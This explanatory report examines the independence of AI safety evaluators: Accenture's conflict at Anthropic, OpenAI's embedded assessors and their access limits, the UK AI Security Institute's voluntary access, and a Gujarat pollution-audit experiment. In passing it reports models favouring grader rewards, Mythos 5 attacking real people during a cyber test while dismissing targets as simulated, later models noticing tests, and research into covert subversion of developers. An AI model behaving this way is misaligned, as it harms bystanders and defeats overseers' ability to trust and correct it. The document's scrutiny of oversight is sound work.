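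Accountants have faced a similar conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture was itself once Andersen Consulting, Arthur Andersen's sister company, but it broke away before the scandal. It's hard to know how far the consulting fees influenced Andersen's audits. The comparison is imperfect because Enron itself paid for both the auditing and the other services, while much of Accenture's income from Claude presumably comes from other companies that want to use it. A list of Anthropic's payments to Accenture would therefore probably miss a large part of the conflict.

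Accenture's work with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is one of several things that reduce the pressure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Claude deal. A client that loses confidence in Claude might hire Accenture to install an OpenAI model instead. In the example above, if Accenture recovered half of the postponed work this way, its expected loss would fall from $16.5 million to $11.5 million.

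Anthropic also needs Accenture. Constellation Research argued that both developers depend on companies like Accenture to reach large businesses, because putting AI to work is harder than advertised. Accenture is behind Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment, so punishing it would be expensive for Anthropic. This makes open retaliation less likely, but it also gives each company a reason not to embarrass the other.

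Accenture has good reasons to look for flaws, too. It runs Claude across its own systems, and clients who suffer an accident after taking its advice will blame Accenture as well as Anthropic. But these are mostly reasons to find problems and get Anthropic to fix them quietly, and they give Accenture much less reason to publish what it finds.

### Anthropic's case for going ahead

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or from a pool that no single developer controls. Such a system could take years to build, and Anthropic's models are improving quickly, so an imperfect evaluator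 that starts now may catch problems that a more independently funded one would start too late to find.

Anthropic's second argument is that Accenture knows how businesses use AI. This is an advantage for some of the planned work. Someone who has installed AI agents at a bank knows which permissions staff tend to grant them and which warnings staff click through, and can design more realistic tests of the safeguards. This knowledge is less obviously useful for assessing the alignment of a model still in training, or for judging how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

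The size of the planned investment also suggests an argument for Accenture based on scale. Permanent teams of outsiders checking every model would require many people, and METR has too few to work inside several developers. Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, although only some of them are probably suited to evaluating frontier models. Accenture can also recruit and train people in many countries at once.

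Anthropic also says that it remains just as responsible for the safety of its models when it uses embedded evaluators, and that they make this responsibility easier to verify. That is fair, but a sceptical reader still has less reason to trust verification by a business partner than by an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic.

The lack of a funding system explains why Anthropic has to pay someone, but not why it should pay a company that sells services built on Claude when it could have offered the same money to an evaluator with no such business. Accenture's knowledge of real deployments is a reason to choose it, but that knowledge comes from the business that creates the conflict of interest. Anthropic could have kept some of the benefit by having Accenture's deployment staff advise on test design and letting another organisation run the tests and write the report.

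### The case against

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and other experts published an open letter on what embedded evaluation needs in order to be credible. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories ask that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they work inside. The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but its conditions are specific enough to apply:

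| What the signatories ask for | Does the Accenture agreement provide it? |
|---|---|
| No developer owns or governs the evaluator | Apparently yes; Accenture is a publicly traded company |
| No other significant commercial business | No |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Undisclosed |
| Full editorial control for the evaluator | Undisclosed, but its rights to publish are more limited than METR's |
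| Confidence that funding will survive an unflattering finding | Undisclosed |

On the second row, Accenture's business with Anthropic is clearly significant. It includes a joint business group, 30,000 trained staff and Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment. The signatories' condition concerns whether the business is significant, not whether the evaluator needs it to survive. Accenture might point out that Anthropic is one of many companies it works with, but it could still have a great deal to lose.

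Anthropic's own test, which rules out equity in the developer and financial or operational dependence on it, is easier for Accenture to pass. Accenture could plausibly say that it doesn't depend on Anthropic because it would survive losing Anthropic's business. By the same reasoning, a large evaluator could take any amount of money from a developer if it earned much more elsewhere. The signatories' version is the better guide to bias, because the managers who would lose the Claude business would probably still worry about losing it, however much Accenture earns from other clients.

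A strict reading of the condition would shrink the pool of evaluators, though. Accenture has a similar deal with OpenAI, so it would fail at both companies. Other big consultancies are also adopting AI and selling it to clients, and many would probably fail for the same reason. That would leave the work to small nonprofits, specialist companies and governments, at least until someone trains many more evaluators. The signatories also want developers to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise. Anthropic has METR and SecureBio as well as Accenture, and a conflicted evaluator does less harm when others can contradict it. But they can do so only if they have studied the same questions with access at least as good.

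Others have criticised the arrangement on more general grounds. Stanciuc's headline contrasted Anthropic's payments to Accenture with Anthropic's statement that evaluation should be funded differently. In October, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. These critics object to Accenture's incentives. They have had no reports to examine so far, and their criticism is not evidence that Accenture has softened its evaluations.

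### No published evaluation so far

As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published an evaluation that Accenture carried out under the agreement. Less than three months had passed since the agreement, about as long as METR needed for its large assessment, and Faculty may have spent much of that time assembling a team. Accenture may also have given Anthropic findings in private. Accenture's publication rights are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether it has no findings yet or has findings it isn't free to publish.

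## OpenAI's four embedded assessors and the limits on their work

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the first four, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI calls them embedded assessors.

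Apollo Research had argued for this kind of access at the end of September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo wrote that outsiders who test only a finished model, shortly before its release, could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo concluded that evaluators need the same access as an employee. The November agreements let outsiders see earlier stages of development, but on much narrower terms.

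### What each group will study

| Assessor | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model as OpenAI trains it? | Models' internal activity, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |
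| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored)? | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments |

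Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal the attempt if they did. Cotra argued that outsiders can't audit much until companies make precise claims. These are more precise than most, but still much easier to refute than to confirm. One clear attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, but finding none might only mean that any attempts were in records Apollo didn't see.

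Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, and some of the results were unflattering to OpenAI. Their joint research showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour whatever the grader seems to reward over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI later invited Apollo back, which is modest evidence that it tolerates bad news, though its own researchers helped produce the finding.

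Of the four assessors, METR has the most freedom within its subject, which is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. METR will set its own priorities and run its own experiments, but the first phase covers only this one run. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

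Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), has a different job. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training and make models safer, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That description is fair, because Goodfire could do the work well without telling the public much about whether OpenAI's models are safe.

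According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the nonprofit nor its staff will take payment for the pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. METR doesn't take cash from developers either, so OpenAI's influence over both groups comes mainly from controlling their access. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks from early December. The two organizations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce has to report on OpenAI while still negotiating for better access.

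### What OpenAI can remove or delay

All four groups can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Both powers have ordinary justifications. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw commonly give the manufacturer time to fix it before they tell the public, because attackers read the reports too. The principles OpenAI proposed in September also included time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

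Delaying a report is easy to defend when it describes a way around a safeguard, but harder when it finds that OpenAI's tests are poor, since attackers gain little from knowing that and customers might want to know immediately. Even a short delay could mean the report appears after OpenAI has replaced the model.

Apollo's terms on redaction are fairly good. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. But most of what an embedded team sees is confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality even if its real objection were that a finding is unfavourable.

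Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it as a company statement) or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it is least able to control. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

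Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a phrase as broad as the one that let Anthropic remove most of METR's best evidence. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. The second restriction is more worrying, because Apollo argued for embedding on the grounds that some of the worst risks appear before release. If Transluce finds such a risk in an internal model, it can't include it in its public report.

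Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's executives don't resolve. This is a safeguard against managers who want to bury a result, but the appeal ends inside OpenAI, and the committee's members have duties to the organisation.

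Apollo and Transluce have the right to describe the limits they worked under. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and considers OpenAI's agreement to them essential. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A reader could then at least tell "we found no deception" apart from "we found no deception in the transcripts OpenAI let us read". The rights also give OpenAI a reason not to refuse access, since it has to expect that a refusal will be published.

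### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI delivered

The terms don't give the assessors employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz concluded the same about the programme as a whole, while praising the choice of assessors and noting that OpenAI set it up voluntarily.

Much of the criticism is about access to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo, so Apollo's team can't ask just anyone at the company why a test was dropped, as an ordinary employee could. If other employees approach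 the team, it has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had rejected someone because they were a security risk or because it thought they would be a nuisance.

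OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Six weeks of access to a model's raw reasoning is far more than a customer gets, and a company that has never hosted outsiders on this scale might reasonably begin with a pilot. But it was already clear that there were no standards when Altman made his promise in September.

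OpenAI presents the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, since the accord asked for much less. He is more troubled that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge, and he takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to the full commitment, and Transluce's plan for "broader and deeper" access next year gives him some grounds for that.

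The limits may already affect what Apollo can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, but Nightingale is Von Arx's group, so it isn't a second independent critic. Apollo's own complaint carries more weight because Apollo still has months of work ahead at OpenAI and a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the company.

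### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest because one of its investors, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, the company Goodfire is assessing. Anthropic was one of several investors in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025.

The size of any stake Anthropic still holds in Goodfire doesn't appear to be public. Later investors may have diluted it, or Anthropic may have sold it. It is also unclear whether the investment gave Anthropic a right to information about Goodfire's business. That right would matter more than the size of the stake, because owning shares doesn't automatically let an investor see what a company learns from its clients.

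Anthropic's financial stake in Goodfire is probably a minor issue. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. At that price, each percentage point of Goodfire would be worth about $50 million, a small sum for Anthropic. Details of how OpenAI trains its largest models would be worth much more. There is no public evidence that Goodfire has passed anything to Anthropic, and leaking information would ruin its business, which depends on developers letting it look inside their models.

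Goodfire also has reasons to please OpenAI, which hosts it and was, at least for a time, a possible buyer. Goodfire reportedly turned down the approach because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That counts in its favour, although it may still want another offer. Its ties to OpenAI and to a rival investor create opposing incentives, but these may not cancel out. OpenAI could blame a harsh report on the rival's investment, and sceptics could dismiss a positive one as a favour to a customer.

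Disclosure would help readers judge the conflict of interest. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard requires evaluators to disclose any ownership by a competitor, though Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. For now, the conflict is more OpenAI's problem than the public's, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and can check them against their own data.

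### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three of the employees who dealt with outside safety groups or worked on related questions. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals on 1 October, said the company suspected that confidential information had been shared with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers' account suggests that this organisation was METR. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with the group.

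OpenAI said the three had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October, which TechCrunch reported the same day. OpenAI answered on 9 October that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises both reports and adds that OpenAI said it dismissed them after an investigation.

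In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe three different situations. Korbak was handling an unprecedented investigation while the company was still writing the rules for it, and he says he tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. He says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. By her account, the incident had nothing to do with outsiders.

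The three also deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their work.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because neither side's statements include the messages in dispute. The two accounts may not conflict much. If the rules were changing from week to week, Korbak could in good faith have shared something that his managers sincerely considered secret. OpenAI is also entitled to protect its secrets, and developers will hesitate to give evaluators access if their own staff pass on whatever they like. The letter's most useful request is therefore a modest one, for OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

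OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, so the researchers' worst fear didn't come true. They had also feared that the company would give outside auditors much narrower access, and Korbak believes this has happened. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak is not a neutral judge of his former employer, but Transluce's description of its own terms supports his claim about access.

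Balesni was one of Apollo's founding members in 2023, so Apollo is now assessing a company that recently dismissed a former colleague of its staff. This could make them resentful of OpenAI or more careful not to appear resentful.

### How an evaluator can lose information without losing access

An assessor given a list of permitted documents at a large company still has to know which ones matter. Staff can explain that a test stopped working in the spring, or that everyone ignores a certain alarm. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. Employees who volunteer this information take a personal risk, mostly for other people's benefit, so even a small increase in that risk may keep them quiet.

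Suppose, for illustration, that 20 employees know about a problem and each independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The assessor then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If the dismissals frighten employees enough to cut each one's chance of mentioning it to 2%, the assessor's chance falls to 33%, even though the assessor's badge, documents and contract are unchanged. The loss is proportionally larger for problems that few people know about. If only two employees know, the assessor's chance falls from 19% to 4%.

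Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues already feel this kind of fear and are now afraid to work in ways that were normal a month earlier. They were well placed to hear about it, but they also had an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, which suggests some boldness at the company. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than telling an outsider alone that a manager's safety test doesn't work.

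Employees on OpenAI's approved list know that the company permits them to talk to Apollo, which is the kind of clarity the dismissed researchers asked for. But other employees can't raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out, and they may have the most awkward things to report, since OpenAI chose who is on the list.

The right to describe restrictions offers little protection here. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, but it can't report a conversation that an employee decided not to start, and it couldn't tell that employee from one who had nothing to report. The assessors could at least publish how many employees outside the approved list approached them, and how many still wanted to talk once OpenAI had to be told.

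## The UK AI Security Institute: public money, voluntary access

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so no developer can cut its budget by cancelling a contract. The institute is also part of a government that could threaten to change the law, which no private evaluator can do. But it still gets unreleased models by asking developers for them, as METR and Apollo Research do.

The institute is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started in 2023 with £100 million of public money. The institute is also one of METR's donors, and it paid Epoch AI for a study in 2024, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Some company money comes in through the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, but that fund pays for outside research, not for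 the institute's tests of their models.

### What it tests and what it needs

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed four priorities: misuse of AI for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, effects on society such as manipulation, AI systems' ability to act on their own, and the strength of developers' safeguards. The institute has since added tests of alignment, and it has attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their models. It had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

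To test a model well, the institute wants a version without safeguards, conversations with the company's own testers, and enough time. It estimated that a quick automated check takes one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting. A deep investigation with human experts can take several weeks. A developer that agrees to an evaluation can therefore still weaken it by handing over the model late.

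The institute prepares for short deadlines by writing its methods and a draft report, including the kinds of claims it expects to make, before it receives a model. This also protects modestly against slanted findings, since it is harder to quietly drop an awkward question once colleagues have approved it. Outsiders would benefit more if they could compare each plan with the final report.

### No developer has to cooperate

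As of early December 2026, no British law requires a developer to give the institute access to a model. In August, Sandle reported for Reuters that the institute had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a power to require access among ten gaps in the UK's rules. It adds that the institute isn't a regulator, and that nothing guarantees action when the institute's assessment differs from the developer's.

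Ministers have wavered on whether to keep access voluntary. The government promised AI legislation in July 2025 and still would not rule it out in August 2026. In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he feared that if Britain acted alone it could lose access to technology developed abroad. His rejection weakens the institute's bargaining position, because developers have less reason to volunteer models if the government has said it won't compel them.

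Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system in July in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He argued that the institute's expertise had secured this access, so anyone who wanted to replace the arrangement had to show that a law would work better. He also called the access "very tenuous".

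Developers benefit from giving the institute access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and attackers that private evaluators lack, and that its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But they think its way of working is under threat because it is built around early access, which depends on the companies' goodwill.

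### The case that public funding gives independence

In *Early lessons*, the institute argues that outside evaluators in general often have legitimacy through their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", including when they choose which risks to study. It says they can check companies' claims about their models, and the public can trust the results more because the evaluators have nothing to gain. State evaluators also bring expertise in national security.

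The UK AI Security Institute does not have to win contracts from Anthropic, and it can spend months on a question that no company would pay to have answered. It also has little commercial reason to protect any particular model, whereas Accenture could lose clients if businesses stopped trusting Claude.

The institute's budget doesn't come from developers, but its case for that budget partly depends on their cooperation. Narayan defended the institute to MPs largely by citing its access to their models. If developers stopped sharing them, the Treasury might reasonably question paying for one of the world's largest teams of model testers.

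*Early lessons* also describes the institute as a "constructive partner" to developers. Helping a company fix its safeguards can make its model safer, but it may also lead the tester to see the company's success as its own.

### Late, limited and withheld access

The institute has had trouble getting models since its first year. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported in 2024 that some developers had not provided models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the summit on AI safety that Britain hosted in November 2023. MPs wanted the government to name them. The problems since then have varied:

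| Model | What happened | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The institute couldn't verify that the final configuration was effective | Charlie Maynard, an MP, in July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A compressed test period produced only interim results | Maynard, in July 2026 |
| Certain advanced models, not named | The United States delayed British access | Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, in July 2026 |
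| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic released it without submitting it to the institute | Press reports in September 2026 |

Narayan disputed Maynard's conclusion. He said that the institute had run a fairly full set of evaluations and that the results appeared in the developers' own documents, and he said he would send the committee more detail. They could both be right, since a team can run many tests and still lack time for the most important ones. The third row involves dependence on the developer's government, whose objection may prevent even a willing developer from sharing a model.

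Narayan also told the committee that the institute had evaluated all the core recent models from the three companies. Two months later, on 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both reported that Anthropic had not given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out. Three days later Amodei published his essay promising outside evaluators more access than ever.

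The timing looks bad because the institute had published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 on 4 August. Anthropic may have been retaliating, but there are more innocent explanations. Mythos 5.1 may have differed too little from its predecessor to seem worth another round of tests. Anthropic may also have hesitated to give a powerful model to a tester whose security had just failed, and the institute was still describing its repairs in October. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, Anthropic was free to leave the institute out, and the institute had no legal way to object.

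### What it can publish

Outsiders can't tell exactly what the institute may publish without a developer's consent, because the detailed terms of its pre-release tests don't appear to be public. It has more freedom with models already on sale, which it can test as a customer, though with the safeguards on.

In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute aims to publish results "where possible". Inside the institute, only people on a named list can see the details of a test, and staff use code names for each company and exercise.

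Some of this secrecy protects the public, but secrecy about access is harder to justify. METR and Apollo Research negotiated the right to disclose what a developer withheld from them. If the institute follows the policy Narayan described, it can't routinely do the same, and the public may not learn that a developer refused to share a model unless a journalist finds out.

### The report on Mythos 5

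The institute can still publish findings that a developer would dislike. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. The institute disclosed this within days. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the institute named both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

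The August disclosure is weak evidence of independence. The institute had left internet access on, so the incident was its own failure too, and the people affected could have gone public if it had kept quiet.

The follow-up is better evidence because nobody forced the institute to do it. On 23 October it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers replayed the test in simulation to study why the model had behaved this way. They found that it often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, but they were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

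Anthropic published its own analysis the same day and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two organisations must have coordinated at least the date. Anthropic presumably also helped with access, since the version of Mythos 5 in the original test wasn't on sale. So Anthropic seems to have let the institute keep studying one model's misconduct after leaving the institute out of the next model's tests.

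They didn't agree on everything. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less but more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic could have left out the second explanation, which is much worse for the company because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test may not behave well for customers.

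However, the institute also had its own interest in the result. A publicly funded evaluator still wants to protect its reputation, and blaming the model shifts blame away from the people who gave it internet access. That interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and the institute accepts that a test environment must contain a model however it behaves.

On 28 September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The model had already been public for more than three weeks, so nobody outside the institute and OpenAI could consider the finding before the release.

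### Staff who move between government and developers

The institute competes with AI companies for staff. In February 2024 it announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. It could hardly test AI models well without such people, but they may have friends at the companies they test, as METR's staff do.

Moves from the institute to developers are more worrying. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector, so its staff have the same financial reason to join a developer as METR's staff do. Civil servants may need permission to take such a job, and sometimes have to wait before starting. That is more protection than most private evaluators have. Politicians and advisers move too. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and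 Microsoft in October 2025. In September 2026, MPs raised the case of a former prime minister's AI adviser who was taking a lobbying role (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### A government that wants the companies' investment

The British government also wants technology and investment from the companies its institute tests. In February 2025, on the day the institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security", the government signed a memorandum with Anthropic that covers the use of AI in public services and Anthropic's work with the institute. A similar memorandum with OpenAI followed in July, covering possible investment in British data centres, use of OpenAI's models in government, and sharing technical information with the institute. Neither memorandum is legally binding. The institute has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind,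 from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft, from May 2026.

These documents make safety testing and economic policy part of the same relationship between the government and developers. A company unhappy with a report could complain to ministers who hope it will build its next data centre in the UK. Narayan told MPs in July that the government's programme of data centre sites had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. In March, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament, he described the institute as helping to ensure AI delivers "UK growth", alongside its work on risk.

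The institute has little formal protection from such pressure. It is part of a ministry, although an earlier plan for legislation would have made it an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*. The government now appears to have put science and technology in the same department as business and trade. If so, the minister responsible for attracting investment also oversees the institute. Parliament has also had difficulty scrutinising the institute. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had still not confirmed a requested meeting after almost two months.

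No public evidence shows that a minister has ever softened one of the institute's reports, and the government has published at least one warning that didn't help its case for growth. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that on 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day and released it. But the letter was about the whole industry, and a government can publish that kind of warning more easily than one about a company it is courting.

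### The US center

CAISI, which tests models for the US government, is part of the Department of Commerce and also relies on voluntary cooperation. The lawyer Tom Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* described Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with CAISI and the British institute in 2025. Captain Compliance's *Governments Want Access Before AI Launches* reports newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

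CAISI has a stronger position than its British counterpart because most leading developers are American companies that need the US government's goodwill on many other matters. It also has a more open commercial conflict of interest, since it tests American models for the Commerce Department, which promotes them abroad. The department renamed the center in 2025 and gave it the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

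The two bodies have often worked together, beginning with tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In July 2026 they jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. That may well be accurate, but the Commerce Department would also have been glad to publish it.

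## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment that changed who paid the auditor

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, but developers still decide whether it gets their models. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the state's environmental regulator ran an experiment in which a group of factories no longer paid or chose their outside auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports how much more truthful the auditors became. No comparable experiment exists for AI evaluators, so people who write about AI audits cite this one.

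### The old system

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections had failed. Each year, a plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm. The firm visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimneys, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Plants picked their own auditors and negotiated the price. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify any firm that filed inaccurate reports. But the board barely reviewed the reports, and the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

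Audit prices were also suspiciously low. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A control group of 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

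- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study. This was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, on unannounced visits soon after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
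- In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

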